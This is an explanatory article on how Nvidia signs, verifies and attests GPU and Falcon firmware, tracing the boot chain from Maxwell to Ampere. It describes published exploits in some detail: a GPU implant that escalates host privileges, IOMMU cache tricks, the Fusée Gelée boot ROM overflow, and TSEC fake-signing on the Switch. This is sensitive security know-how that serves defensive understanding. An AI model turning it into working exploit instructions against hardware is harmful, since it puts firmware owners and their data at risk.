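# Code signing, secure boot and attestation for GPU and AI accelerator firmware

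## What firmware a GPU runs and how it is checked

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, and most large AI models train on clusters of them. Besides the cores that do this arithmetic, a GPU contains several much smaller processors that sequence its power and clocks, schedule its work and handle its security. The software on these small processors is firmware. It runs beneath the operating system and the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. Some of it can access memory that ordinary programs cannot. Someone who replaced it could in principle read or alter whatever the GPU handles, including the weights of a model in training, and security tools on the host machine rarely inspect this firmware.

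For this reason, vendors sign their firmware with a cryptographic key and build GPUs that will not run privileged code without a valid signature. Recent GPUs can also report to a remote party which firmware they loaded. Much of what outsiders know about how Nvidia does this comes from people who write open-source Linux drivers for its GPUs, some of whom are now Nvidia engineers.

### The firmware on a data-centre GPU

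The first code to run is the boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Because nobody can update it, it is a natural root of trust, the component whose correctness everyone has to assume. For the same reason, a bug in it stays for the life of the chip.

The next piece of firmware is the VBIOS, an image stored in a flash chip on the card. Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes its layout on one Nvidia Ampere chip: a standard PC start-up image, a display driver for use before the operating system loads, and two "FwSec" images that hold code for the small processors. The most important code, FWSEC, loads further firmware onto the other processors after a reset. According to Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)*, one program it starts then sets the GPU's memory timings, brings up power in the right order, configures the clocks and manages heat. All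 of this work happens before the operating system's GPU driver loads, and most of the GPU is unusable until it is done.

The driver supplies the rest of the firmware at each start. The largest piece is for the GSP (GPU System Processor), the controller that runs most of Nvidia's resource-management code. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, it ships with the driver as ordinary files in a system directory on the host's disk. Patchew's *gpu: nova-core* (2025), an archived set of changes to a new Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, shows how the firmware is loaded. The driver loads a program called Booter onto SEC2, a security processor. Booter loads a small bootloader onto the GSP, and the bootloader verifies and loads the main GSP firmware. The driver uses SEC2 because only signed code in heavy-secure mode, the most privileged mode of Nvidia's older microcontrollers, may load code onto the GSP.

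Nvidia's GSP firmware contains a lot of code. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that the GSP files for three generations of GeForce cards took up 62 MB, while AMD's entire folder, covering more than a decade of GPUs, took up 80 MB. Other Nvidia firmware is stored inside the proprietary driver's binary, according to the blog threedots.ovh, so anyone who replaces the driver also replaces that firmware.

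| Firmware | Where it sits | When it runs | Who can normally replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | In the silicon | First, at power-on | Nobody |
| VBIOS | Flash chip on the card | At reset, before the driver loads | An administrator of the host, or anyone with the password of the server's management controller |
| Booter, GSP bootloader, GSP firmware | Files on the host's disk | Each time the driver starts the GPU | An administrator of the host |

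The last column shows who can install a new image. Whether the GPU then runs it depends on the checks below.

A server adds more firmware around the GPUs. For the DGX H100, Nvidia's server for its Hopper-generation H100 GPUs, the *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists seven updatable components on the GPU tray alone, including the VBIOS, the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs to each other, external root-of-trust chips and a programmable logic chip. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* describes how an administrator can update them from the host's command line or over the network. The network route goes through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer in the server for remote maintenance. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* gives a single command that uses a BMC user name and password to update the whole tray in about eleven minutes. Owners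 of single cards depend more on the seller. In the forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, users whose VBIOS was too old for confidential computing got a newer image from their system vendor.

### What unsigned firmware allowed

Before the Maxwell generation, Nvidia's older family of microcontrollers, the Falcons, ran code from the driver without requiring a signature. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated an attack that exploited this on a Tesla C2075, a compute card from the earlier Fermi generation. The attacker is assumed to be able to load a module into the Linux kernel briefly, for example through a kernel exploit, and to have only an ordinary user account afterwards.

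Anyone who can load kernel modules already controls the machine. Zhu and colleagues argue that such an attacker still has a reason to target the GPU, because malicious code is easier to hide there. They knew of no tools that looked for malicious code on a GPU, whereas many look for a compromised kernel.

The researchers picked the Falcon that manages switching between programs, partly because it has more memory than the other Falcons nearby and partly because Linux includes an open-source version of its code. They wrote their addition in C, compiled it with tools from the reverse-engineering community, and copied it into the Falcon's memory through the GPU's control registers. The addition took up 4 KB of a 16 KB space that also held 3 KB of original code, and the original functions kept working. The added code ran in short bursts on a timer because longer interruptions slowed the graphics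 or locked up the GPU.

Each time its timer fired, the code read five locations in GPU memory, 1 GB apart, and looked for a secret string. The attacker triggered it by running an unprivileged GPU program that filled 3 GB of memory with copies of the string. The Falcon then wrote directly to the host's memory, overwriting the record where Linux keeps a running process's privileges, which gave the attacker's shell higher privileges. The trigger worked in all ten trials. The researchers did not find the code when they searched the regions of the GPU that the CPU can see, or when they ran the only forensic tool for GPU memory they could locate.

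The researchers demonstrated the full attack only with the open-source nouveau driver. With Nvidia's own microcode, they showed only that they could insert simple code without visible effect. The driver reloads this microcode whenever it initialises the GPU, so an implant of this kind should not survive a restart, although a malicious VBIOS would.

The main obstacle to the attack was the IOMMU, hardware that checks each memory access from a device against a table of permitted pages that the operating system keeps. The attack worked if the IOMMU was off or in a "pass-through" mode that skips these checks. Such configurations were common in 2017, when several major Linux distributions shipped with Intel's IOMMU disabled and Nvidia's direct transfers between GPUs required it to be off.

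When an administrator switched the IOMMU on, Linux by default used a "deferred" mode that empties the IOMMU's whole cache of permissions within ten milliseconds of a page's removal. This mode defeated the attack, but the "strict" mode, which most people considered safer, did not, because it clears only the individual entries that Linux itself removes. Zhu and colleagues planted a malicious entry in the table, had the GPU use it so that the IOMMU cached it, and then overwrote the table. The cached permission lasted more than a day on an idle machine and at least an hour while the machine streamed web radio. It could still be read after a minute of 480p video streaming, but a 720p stream made the attack fail. An attacker in the kernel could also switch Linux from deferred to strict mode by changing one variable. In their 2016 preprint, Zhu and colleagues blamed Linux because the IOMMU hardware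 of the day could have stopped all their attacks.

Linux now turns the IOMMU on by default, according to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, though administrators can disable it with a start-up option, and some do for speed or compatibility. SLAC's *Set Up GPUDirect RDMA*, a guide to moving laboratory data straight into a GPU, tells readers to turn it off.

An attack on host memory does not need malicious firmware either. In 2026 researchers carried out such attacks with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Firmware signature checks do not prevent this. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes GeForge, which corrupts the GPU's page tables to get a root shell on the host, but requires the IOMMU to be off. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports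 that another attack, GPUBreach, obtained a root shell with the IOMMU on, using an RTX A6000 workstation card.

From the Maxwell generation on, a Falcon could still run unsigned code, but that code could not use certain hardware features. On Pascal, unsigned code could not access physical memory on most Falcons. Zhu and colleagues expected this restriction to complicate or prevent their attack, but they did not test it.

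### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length, such as a firmware image, into a short number of fixed length called a hash. With a good hash function, any change to the file, however small, gives a different hash, and nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

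Toy numbers make the mechanism visible. Take a firmware image of four bytes: 12, 7, 30 and 5. For a hash, multiply each byte by its position, add the results, and keep the remainder after division by 33:

12×1 + 7×2 + 30×3 + 5×4 = 136, remainder 4.

The vendor's private key is 7. To sign, the vendor raises the hash to the seventh power and again keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, the vendor ships the image with the signature 16. The device holds the public key, 3. It cubes the signature to get 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33. It also hashes the image itself and gets 4. The two values match, so the image may run.

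Now an attacker changes the third byte from 30 to 31. The sum becomes 139 and the hash becomes 7. The old signature still yields 4, so the check fails. The attacker needs a new signature whose cube leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The vendor could compute it from the private key (7⁷ = 823,543, remainder 28). With a modulus this small, anyone else could find it by trying every number, or could just as easily alter two bytes so that the toy hash stayed the same. Real systems prevent both attacks by using much larger numbers and better hash functions. The Linux kernel's *fsp.rs* (2026), part of the driver code for Nvidia's newer GPUs, provides for a 48-byte hash and a 3,072-bit public key.

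A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the code is free of bugs or is the latest version.

### Four different checks

Four separate things can happen to a firmware image, although people often use "secure boot" and "attestation" loosely for everything that involves a signature. The example here is a VBIOS in which someone has altered one byte.

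The device checks a new image's signature before writing it to flash. Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update*, which covers its network cards, describes how the device also disables the commands that let software write to the flash directly. Nvidia's *Security* describes a "Secure Flash" feature on the DGX H100 with the same purpose. The signature check rejects the altered VBIOS if it arrives through the normal updater. However, someone can bypass the updater by attaching a hardware programmer to the flash chip, and the images that the driver loads from disk are never written to flash.

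At boot, the device checks the image again before running it, however it got into flash. This is secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. The chain has to start with something an attacker cannot change. On BlueField, a line of network processors, Nvidia keeps the public key outside the chip and burns only a hash of that key into it. The boot ROM checks the key against the hash and uses it to verify the first piece of code, which then verifies the next. FWSEC has a similar role on a GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it verifies firmware after a reset, before it loads code onto the other processors. If the altered byte is in code that this chain covers, that code does not run. Secure boot does not stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in a signed program after the program has passed the check.

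During measurement, the device hashes each piece of firmware and some settings as it starts, and stores the hashes where later code cannot rewrite them. It does not compare them with expected values, so a device that only measured its firmware would still run an altered VBIOS and store an accurate hash of it.

Remote attestation uses that record. The device signs its measurements with its own key and sends them to another party, who compares them with the values the vendor publishes in a signed reference manifest. The altered VBIOS shows up as a mismatch. Attestation doesn't stop the firmware from running, so it protects a workload only if someone requests the report, checks it properly and withholds the work when the values are wrong.

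### Fuses and rollback

Signatures do not expire, so if a vendor signs version 1, discovers a vulnerability in it and signs a repaired version 2, the signature on version 1 remains valid. An attacker who can install firmware may then reinstall version 1 and exploit the vulnerability. This is called rollback, and the usual defence is a fuse, a bit on the chip that the manufacturer or the device can burn once and nobody can restore.

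Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes how the company's automotive chips reject old firmware. Each image has a version number in its signed header, and the chip stops the boot if that number is lower than the minimum stored in its fuses. For Nvidia's own firmware, the minimum is the sum of two counts: one that Nvidia burns at the factory, and one that can be raised after the device is sold if the device's maker has opted in. After a patch is released, the vulnerable older version can therefore still boot until someone raises the minimum.

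On these chips, the Falcon firmware checks its own version against the fuses, and no version check by the program that loads it has been specified yet. This is weaker than having the loader check, because outdated firmware has to start running before it can reject itself.

Nvidia's GPUs also have version fuses. The driver code in the Linux kernel's *fwsec.rs* reads a fuse value from the GPU and searches the VBIOS for a signature made for that value. If an image carries signatures for versions 1, 2 and 3 and the fuse value is 3, the driver picks the third; if the value is 4, it finds no match and stops. The driver needs the matching signature because the GSP requires it before running FWSEC in heavy-secure mode. The search itself is not a defence, because an attacker who controls the host can rewrite the driver.

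How far a data-centre operator can roll back firmware depends on where the vendor has set such limits. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a return from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported", which might mean that fuses block the downgrade or only that Nvidia won't help with it. Other downgrades are routine maintenance. The April 2024 edition of Nvidia's DGX H100 update guide explains how to force one. The administrator sets a flag on the BMC, installs the older package and clears the flag. Nvidia still listed the procedure in August 2026.

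### Who the attackers are

How much any of this is worth depends on who is attacking. Four kinds of attacker differ in what they can reach.

A host administrator, whether an employee or an intruder who has stolen an employee's access, has full control of the operating system and usually has the BMC password too. This person can remotely replace the driver and its firmware files, run the updater, force a downgrade and turn off the IOMMU. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who briefly has roughly this access, but without the BMC.

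A cloud tenant rents a machine, or a virtual machine with a GPU attached. A tenant with administrator rights inside it can choose which driver images the GPU receives, but the provider normally keeps control of the BMC and the physical hardware. A malicious tenant is a threat mainly because another customer gets the same GPU afterwards. Tenants can also be victims, and they have no direct way to inspect the firmware on a machine that someone else runs.

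An attacker with physical access to the card may be a technician, a reseller or anyone else in the supply chain. They can rewrite the flash chip with a programmer, which bypasses the check at flashing, and can also tamper with voltages or read signals from the wiring. Protection against this attacker depends mostly on the boot ROM and the fuses.

Anyone who controls the vendor's signing key can sign malicious firmware, whether that is the vendor, a rogue employee, a thief or a government that compels the vendor to sign. This firmware passes the checks at flashing and at boot because its signature is valid. Attestation could still expose it, since a verifier compares the firmware's hash with a list of known versions, which would not include the malicious one. An attacker who can also sign reference manifests can add the malicious version's hash to the list.

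## Nvidia's signed boot from Maxwell to Ampere

Zhu and colleagues' implant worked because the Falcons in their Fermi card ran any code the driver gave them. Nvidia began to change this with the Maxwell generation. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (2014), Ritger, who worked at Nvidia, warned the developers of nouveau that parts of the new chips would respond only to Falcon firmware signed by Nvidia. Few parts were restricted at first, but Ritger expected the list to grow slowly with each generation.

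The Falcon predates Maxwell by several generations, although press accounts sometimes date it to the GeForce 900 series, the second wave of Maxwell cards. According to *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021), Nvidia designed the Falcon to replace another company's processor in its video decoder, first used it in the G98 chip, and then reused it all over the GPU. The GeForce 900 series added enforced signing. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*, Nvidia enforced signatures on the VBIOS from the same series, largely to stop counterfeiters. Most fake cards disappeared, as did the option of modifying the firmware for overclocking.

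### The three Falcon modes

hexkyz and SciresM, two pseudonymous researchers, studied the Falcon inside the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch. It belongs to the Maxwell generation. Some Falcons, including that one, contain a cryptographic unit, and these can run in three modes.

Every Falcon has a non-secure mode, in which the host copies code into the Falcon's instruction memory and starts the processor at address zero. The code runs unchecked and has no special privileges.

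Heavy-secure mode gives code "access to pretty much everything on the chip", according to Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. On the Tegra X1, hexkyz and SciresM found that this access includes a way around the chip's IOMMU. Only code with a valid Nvidia signature can enter this mode, and the Falcon's hardware checks the signature. While the code runs, the host cannot read or write the Falcon's memory. That protects Nvidia's code from a hostile driver, but it would also hide malicious code that reached this mode.

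Light-secure mode lies between the two. It resembles non-secure mode, except that the code gets its own privileges when it accesses memory outside the Falcon. On Ampere, the large GSP firmware runs in this mode.

The Tegra X1's Falcon always starts in non-secure mode, so it has to climb to heavy-secure mode from code that the host controls. hexkyz and SciresM worked out the steps:

1. The non-secure code copies the signed program into instruction memory and marks those blocks as secure.
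2. It puts the program's 16-byte signature into a register of the cryptographic unit.
3. It records the program's address and size in another register, and jumps into the program.
4. The jump raises a hidden exception. The hardware locks the host out of the Falcon's memory and switches to the boot ROM, which checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the program starts in heavy-secure mode.

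If the check fails, the processor halts, according to Switchbrew's *TSEC* (2019), part of a wiki on the Switch's hardware. Because the lock comes before the check, the host cannot replace the program between the check and the start.

The boot ROM checks only heavy-secure code. A heavy-secure program has to verify the signature on light-secure code in software. The hardware lets only heavy-secure code write to the register that starts a Falcon's switch into light-secure mode. Otherwise, the host could give light-secure privileges to unverified code.

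According to the Linux kernel documentation, non-secure firmware also needs a heavy-secure loader. That cannot be true of every Falcon, since hexkyz uploaded unsigned code to the one in the Switch, and a comment in the kernel driver describes non-secure mode as running unsigned code without privileges. The documentation may describe how Nvidia's firmware is normally loaded rather than a hardware limit.

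### Privilege masks

Software controls a GPU through registers, numbered locations that each set or report something about the hardware, such as a clock speed or the boundary of a protected memory region. Signing would achieve little if unsigned code could write to the same registers as signed code. From the GM20x chips of the GeForce 900 series on, some essential Falcons can therefore access certain registers only if Nvidia has signed their firmware and a heavy-secure Falcon has loaded it, according to Courbot (2016), in *[PATCH v2 2/5] core*.

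The chip enforces this with privilege masks, which are sets of bits that record which privilege levels may read a register or group of registers and which may write to it. Non-secure mode is level 0, light-secure mode is level 2 and heavy-secure mode is level 3. Ordinary accesses from the host also count as level 0. If a register's mask allows every level to read but only level 3 to write, the driver can read the current value, but the chip rejects writes from the driver and from light-secure firmware.

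The Linux driver relies on registers that behave this way. It reads the boundaries of a write-protected region in the GPU's memory to confirm that the region exists, but only heavy-secure code can create it.

The masks are stored in registers that heavy-secure code can change. An attacker who runs code in heavy-secure mode, even briefly, can open the masks on other registers and then continue the attack from an ordinary program on the host. A single bug in a small signed program can therefore undo restrictions across the chip.

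At first the masks covered little. In 2014, Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* reported that the lack of signed firmware would initially prevent drivers from programming some thermal settings. Within two years, nouveau could not start a new card's graphics engine without Nvidia's signed firmware.

### The boot chain on an Ampere card

The fullest public description of the Ampere boot chain is in the Linux kernel's documentation for Nova, the new open-source driver. An Nvidia engineer, Fernandes (2025), in *[PATCH v3 7/7] Documentation*, compiled the chapter on the Falcon from public documents and open-source drivers, so it is a good guide to the order of events but omits details that Nvidia has not published. The documentation uses the GA102, a chip found in GeForce and workstation cards, as its example.

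| Code | Processor it runs on | Mode | What checks its signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FWSEC | GSP | Heavy-secure | The GSP's boot ROM |
| Device initialisation | Power management unit (PMU) | Light-secure | FWSEC |
| Booter | SEC2 | Heavy-secure | SEC2's boot ROM |
| GSP firmware | GSP | Light-secure | Booter, with the help of a small bootloader |

The chain starts with the VBIOS, whose images are stored one after another in the flash chip. The start-up image (type 0x00) and the display driver (type 0x03) contain code for the host's processor, and the two "FwSec" images (both type 0xE0) contain code for the Falcons. The second FwSec image holds FWSEC, but it is unclear why there are two, according to Linux kernel documentation.

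After a reset, before any driver loads, FWSEC runs on the GSP in heavy-secure mode, verifies the device-initialisation program and loads it onto the PMU in light-secure mode. According to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the Linux kernel documentation, FWSEC then clears the GPU's memory, though on consumer cards it clears only part before the driver starts and leaves the rest for later. The Linux driver waits for this whole stage and gives up if it does not finish.

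The driver now needs FWSEC again, for a different command. To find it, the driver follows a table in the first VBIOS image to a lookup table in the last image, where entry 0x85 gives the location of FWSEC. Someone who altered these tables could send the driver to the wrong code, but the GSP's boot ROM would reject that code unless Nvidia had signed it. The genuine image includes several RSA signatures of 384 bytes each, and the driver attaches the one that matches the chip's fuses.

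The second command creates the write-protected region, WPR2. The driver specifies an address and a size, and FWSEC reserves that part of the GPU's memory and writes power management data to it. From then on, only heavy-secure code can access the region.

Before this step, the driver in the Linux kernel checks whether the region already exists. If it does, the driver stops and reports that the GPU needs a reset. After FWSEC has run, the driver aborts if FWSEC returned an error code, or if the region is missing or starts at the wrong address. These checks catch a failed start, but an attacker who controls the host can delete them from the driver. Such an attacker still cannot create the region, because only heavy-secure code can do that.

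The driver next reads Booter from disk, again uses the fuses to select a signature, and loads Booter onto SEC2, where the boot ROM verifies it. The Linux kernel's *booter.rs* stops with an error if the chip's fuses require a newer version than the file provides. The same code would pass along an unsigned Booter, but this is harmless because SEC2's boot ROM, not the driver, enforces the signature check.

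Once Booter is running, the driver gives it the address of a table that lists the memory locations of the GSP firmware and the protected region. Linux kernel documentation describes Booter's task as authenticating the GSP firmware and starting it in light-secure mode, but in practice Booter leaves the final check to the small GSP bootloader, according to Courbot (2025), in *[PATCH v5 09/12] gpu*.

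If Booter returns a nonzero value, the driver reports an error and abandons the boot. It also gives up if the GSP's main processor core has not become active within five seconds. If an administrator changed one byte of the GSP firmware on disk, the GPU would therefore not start, and the failure would probably alert anyone using it for a training run.

SEC2 also needs its own firmware once Booter has finished. This firmware runs in light-secure mode, so the host's processor cannot load it, and neither can the GSP firmware, which is itself light-secure. The GSP therefore pauses its firmware and runs a heavy-secure program supplied by the driver. That program verifies and starts SEC2's firmware, and the GSP then resumes its own.

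The A100, Ampere's data-centre card, uses a different chip, the GA100, and does not follow this description exactly. Nvidia engineer Timur Tabi (2026) explains in *gpu: nova-core: add ImemNonSecure section infrastructure* that its Booter, like that of the older Turing cards, has an additional non-secure section, whereas the GA102 and later chips, according to LWN, use only secure instruction memory. The A100 therefore probably still enters heavy-secure mode from non-secure code, much as the Tegra X1 does. Open-source support for the GA100 is partial and experimental, so outsiders have tested less of its boot sequence than of the GA102's.

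In the next generation, Nvidia replaced most of this sequence with a single processor, the FSP, that verifies the first GSP code itself, according to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation.

### The cost to nouveau

Nouveau's developers had reverse-engineered the Falcon and written their own firmware for it, which Zhu and colleagues later modified. On a GeForce 900 card, that firmware could no longer access the registers it needed. The developers could display a picture, but they could not start the graphics engine for 3D work without files from Nvidia.

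Nvidia did not intend to shut them out permanently. In the 2014 announcement, Ritger also asked how the company could best publish its firmware for nouveau to redistribute. This was difficult partly because Nvidia's engineers changed the firmware and the proprietary driver together and did not keep new firmware compatible with old drivers, but firmware for Linux has to keep working with old kernels indefinitely.

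The first signed files took almost seventeen months to appear. Courbot (2016), in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, released them and apologized for the delay. They included a heavy-secure PMU loader that Nvidia had built specially for nouveau. The driver packs the firmware and its signatures into one block. The loader copies this block into a write-protected region of the GPU's memory, checks the signatures there and starts the verified firmware on the other Falcons. Copying the block before checking it prevents the host from replacing the firmware after it has passed.

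This loader could start only the graphics firmware. The PMU also needed signed firmware to manage power and clock speeds, and Nvidia had not supplied a version that nouveau could use. After the graphics files reached the standard Linux firmware collection, Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* still listed clock control among the missing functions.

The cards therefore stayed at their boot clock speeds, which are usually very low, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* noted. Owners of Maxwell and Pascal cards needed Nvidia's proprietary driver for full performance.

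From Turing on, the GSP firmware manages power itself, so an open-source driver that loads Nvidia's GSP files can also control the clocks. But the driver cannot replace those files with its own. The check that blocks an implant also prevents owners from running firmware whose source code they have read, so they have to trust Nvidia's binaries.

### What the design assumes

The boot chain protects a GPU only if the signed code has no exploitable bugs, the signing keys stay secret and the chip reads its fuses correctly.

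The assumption about bugs is hard to meet because heavy-secure programs take input from the host. The driver chooses the command that FWSEC runs and the address and size of the protected region, and it supplies the table that Booter reads. A hostile administrator can set any of these values, and signing the program does not make them safe. If one of them makes a signed program overwrite its own memory, the attacker may gain control in heavy-secure mode, with access to every register on the chip. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Jon Pry of Arizona State University published such a bug in June 2026, a flaw in the Falcon's stack protection that an attacker can exploit without the signing keys.

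Because the large GSP firmware runs in light-secure mode, a bug in it does not directly let an attacker create protected regions or rewrite the most restrictive masks. But the firmware manages most of the GPU's resources, so an attacker who controlled it could probably still interfere with a workload.

The 16-byte signatures on the Tegra X1 are message authentication codes, short tags made with a secret key. Unlike in the earlier toy example with RSA signatures, the same key both creates and checks a tag, so every chip contains the key an attacker would need to sign malicious code. Nvidia tries to keep this key inside the hardware. The cryptographic unit has 64 secrets in fuses, and, according to hexkyz and SciresM, access rules determine whether code may read a secret or only use it as a key.

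The boot ROM that the Linux driver uses on the GA102 supports both AES, the cipher behind the older codes, and 3,072-bit RSA. The driver selects RSA, so the chip needs only the public key, and an attacker who took the chip apart could not use that key to sign firmware. They would need the private key to leak from Nvidia. A leak would be hard to fix because nobody can rewrite the boot ROMs of cards already sold.

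The defence against rollback depends on the fuses. In the Linux kernel code, Booter's signatures are ordered from the newest version to the oldest, and a fuse value of 0 selects the oldest. The boot ROM validates the signature against the same fuses, so a chip that wrongly read them as zero would probably accept old firmware that Nvidia meant to block.

Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, disturbed the supply voltage of a GA100, the A100's chip, at the right moment and could then burn fuses of her choice. Burning certain fuses on the GA100 loosens restrictions, whereas a secure design should let burning a fuse only tighten them, because a burned fuse cannot be restored.

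## The break of Nvidia's security processor in the Nintendo Switch

Two of these assumptions, that signed code has no exploitable bugs and that the keys stay secret, had already proved false on the Nintendo Switch. The console's Tegra X1 chip contains a Falcon called the TSEC (Tegra Security Coprocessor). People who wanted to run their own software on the Switch spent several years attacking the TSEC, and their published work shows in detail how Nvidia's hardware checked a Falcon signature.

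The TSEC normally manages the keys for HDCP, the copy protection on HDMI video. Nintendo also used it at start-up, when a signed program on the TSEC combined a secret unique to the chip with other data to make a key that the console needed to decrypt the rest of its software.

At first few people had a reason to attack the TSEC, because anyone who controlled the console could run Nintendo's program unmodified and copy the key it produced, as vbe0201 explains in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*. A bug elsewhere on the chip later gave more people a reason to attack it.

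### Fusée Gelée, a bug that no update can repair

The processor that starts the Tegra X1 has its own boot ROM, separate from the TSEC's. This ROM includes a recovery mode that lets a computer load software over USB onto a device that no longer starts. Recovery mode accepts only commands that carry an RSA signature or an AES-based authentication code. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes Fusée Gelée, a way around this check.

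The bug is in the code that answers routine USB requests. One of these answers should be two bytes long, but the boot ROM let the connected computer choose the length, up to 65,535 bytes. It copied the answer into a much smaller buffer and overwrote the stack, the memory that holds the address of the instruction to return to after a subroutine. The attacker could control the data written there because the boot ROM stores an incoming program before checking its signature. The attacker's code then ran before the chip had locked its fuses, so it could also read the keys in them. A stronger signature scheme would not have helped, because the boot ROM never reached the signature check.

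Nvidia can correct a boot ROM to some extent while it is still making the chips, by storing small patches in fuses. On a finished device, the manufacturer has burned another fuse that blocks access to those patches. This stops an attacker from changing what the boot ROM does, but it also stops Nvidia from repairing the ROM. Temkin proposed no fix for devices already sold and suggested only telling their owners, so that they could switch to other devices.

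According to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a revised chip in later consoles fixed the bug. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Tegra X1 as its example of an unpatchable root of trust. It warns that owners may have to replace such devices.

The attacker needs access to the USB port and a way to force the chip into recovery mode. On a games console, the attacker is usually the owner, who has both. Fail0verflow, another hacking group, wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that the bug was "so obvious" that several people had found it independently. The group released its own version of the attack partly because it expected sellers of piracy chips to release one if it didn't.

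### Nintendo moves its trust to the TSEC

By then, Nintendo had sold millions of vulnerable consoles. In November 2018 it released system version 6.2.0, which made the TSEC take over from the boot processor partway through start-up, decrypt the next bootloader and restart the boot processor with it. In *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, plutooo calls this version a "stroke of genius". An attacker could still control the boot processor from the start, but only signed code on the TSEC could make the keys for the new bootloader.

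Before decrypting anything, the TSEC program checked several hardware registers to confirm that it was running on a console in the expected state. The researchers left the program unchanged, so its signature remained valid. They defeated the checks by configuring the chip's IOMMU to redirect the TSEC's memory accesses to pages they had filled with the values the checks required. The TSEC then decrypted the bootloader and wrote its keys where the researchers could read them.

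Nintendo blocked this route a couple of months later, in version 7.0.0, by having the program use heavy-secure mode's privilege to bypass the IOMMU. To continue, the researchers had to run their own code in that mode.

### A flaw in genuinely signed code

The attack exploited a flaw in the older signed program, which made the per-console key. To check that nobody had altered the unsigned code that launched it, the program computed an authentication code for the unsigned part and compared the result with a stored value. But it left the computed value in memory that the host could read afterwards. An attacker could alter the unsigned part, run the program to get the correct value for the altered version, and store that value for the next run. hexkyz found this flaw in January 2018 and at first saw little use for it.

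The same program also copied the unsigned code into its working memory, taking the length of the copy from an unsigned table. An attacker could enter a false length to make the copy overwrite the stack, much as in Fusée Gelée. Only authenticated code runs in heavy-secure mode, so the attacker could not add new instructions, but could use return-oriented programming to choose which fragments of the existing code ran and in what order.

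The Falcon's design gave attackers another way to get the same result. Unsigned code can enter a signed program with a call, which puts a return address on the stack, or with a jump, which does not. If an attacker jumps into a program written to be called, the program finishes by returning to whatever address the attacker left on the stack. hexkyz and SciresM consider this a design flaw because every programmer who writes secure code for a Falcon has to remember to guard against it.

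Nintendo could have shipped a corrected program, but an attacker could still have loaded the old one, since the processor has no version fuses to limit rollback. Switchbrew notes that nobody can revoke signed Falcon code on this chip without new hardware. According to vbe0201, this is why the program was never repaired.

### Fake-signing

Stringing together fragments of someone else's program is slow, and the researchers wanted to run whole programs of their own. To do that, they needed signatures that the TSEC would accept, so they had to find out how it checked them.

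The Falcon handles code in pages of 256 bytes. When a signed program is about to start, the boot ROM feeds its pages and their addresses through a hash function built from the AES cipher, which gives a 16-byte digest. It then makes two more calculations, where AES(k, x) means x encrypted with the key k:

authentication key = AES(chip secret, seed)

signature = AES(authentication key, digest)

If the result equals the signature that the host supplied, the program runs in heavy-secure mode. The host also supplies the seed, which is zero for all of Nvidia's official code.

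Nvidia had not published this method, but the researchers were able to reconstruct it because the boot ROM does not erase the cryptographic unit's registers when it finishes, and one of the signed programs did not erase them when it started. SciresM and a colleague, motezazer, could not read some of the leftover values, but they could test whether two of them were equal, which let them work out how the values were related. SciresM then found the core of the hash function in about an hour by trying combinations of operations on a page of zeros. Since the hash function uses no secret, only the authentication key still protected the system.

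An attacker could get that key from the chip itself. The cryptographic unit has a command that encrypts the running program's signature with one of the chip's secrets and lets the program read the result. Nvidia intended this command to give each signed program keys that no other program could make. But the same calculation produces the authentication key, with a seed in place of the signature, and the boot ROM does not check that the seed is zero. Someone who controlled any one signed program could therefore obtain an authentication key that the boot ROM would accept, without reading the secret used to make it.

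The researchers call this fake-signing. It turned a bug in one signed program into the ability to run any program in heavy-secure mode.

A fake-signed program has a different signature from Nintendo's program, so it derives different keys. For this reason, Switchbrew does not count fake-signing as a break of the whole cryptographic system. This limit mattered to people who wanted Nintendo's keys, but it would matter much less to someone who only wanted to run malicious firmware with full privileges.

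SciresM and motezazer got around the limit for some programs. The boot ROM checks an encrypted program before decrypting it, and the signature does not cover the setting that controls decryption. With the wrong setting, the processor ran a scrambled version of a genuine program while that program's signature was still loaded. In some cases the scrambled bytes happened to send the processor to the attackers' code. The two found this method less than a day before Nintendo released version 7.0.0, and used it to extract that version's keys.

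### The Falcon's own boot ROM

hexkyz and SciresM expected that a later update might block these routes, so in early 2019 they attacked the Falcon's boot ROM. Nobody outside Nvidia could read its code, because the hardware allows software only to run it.

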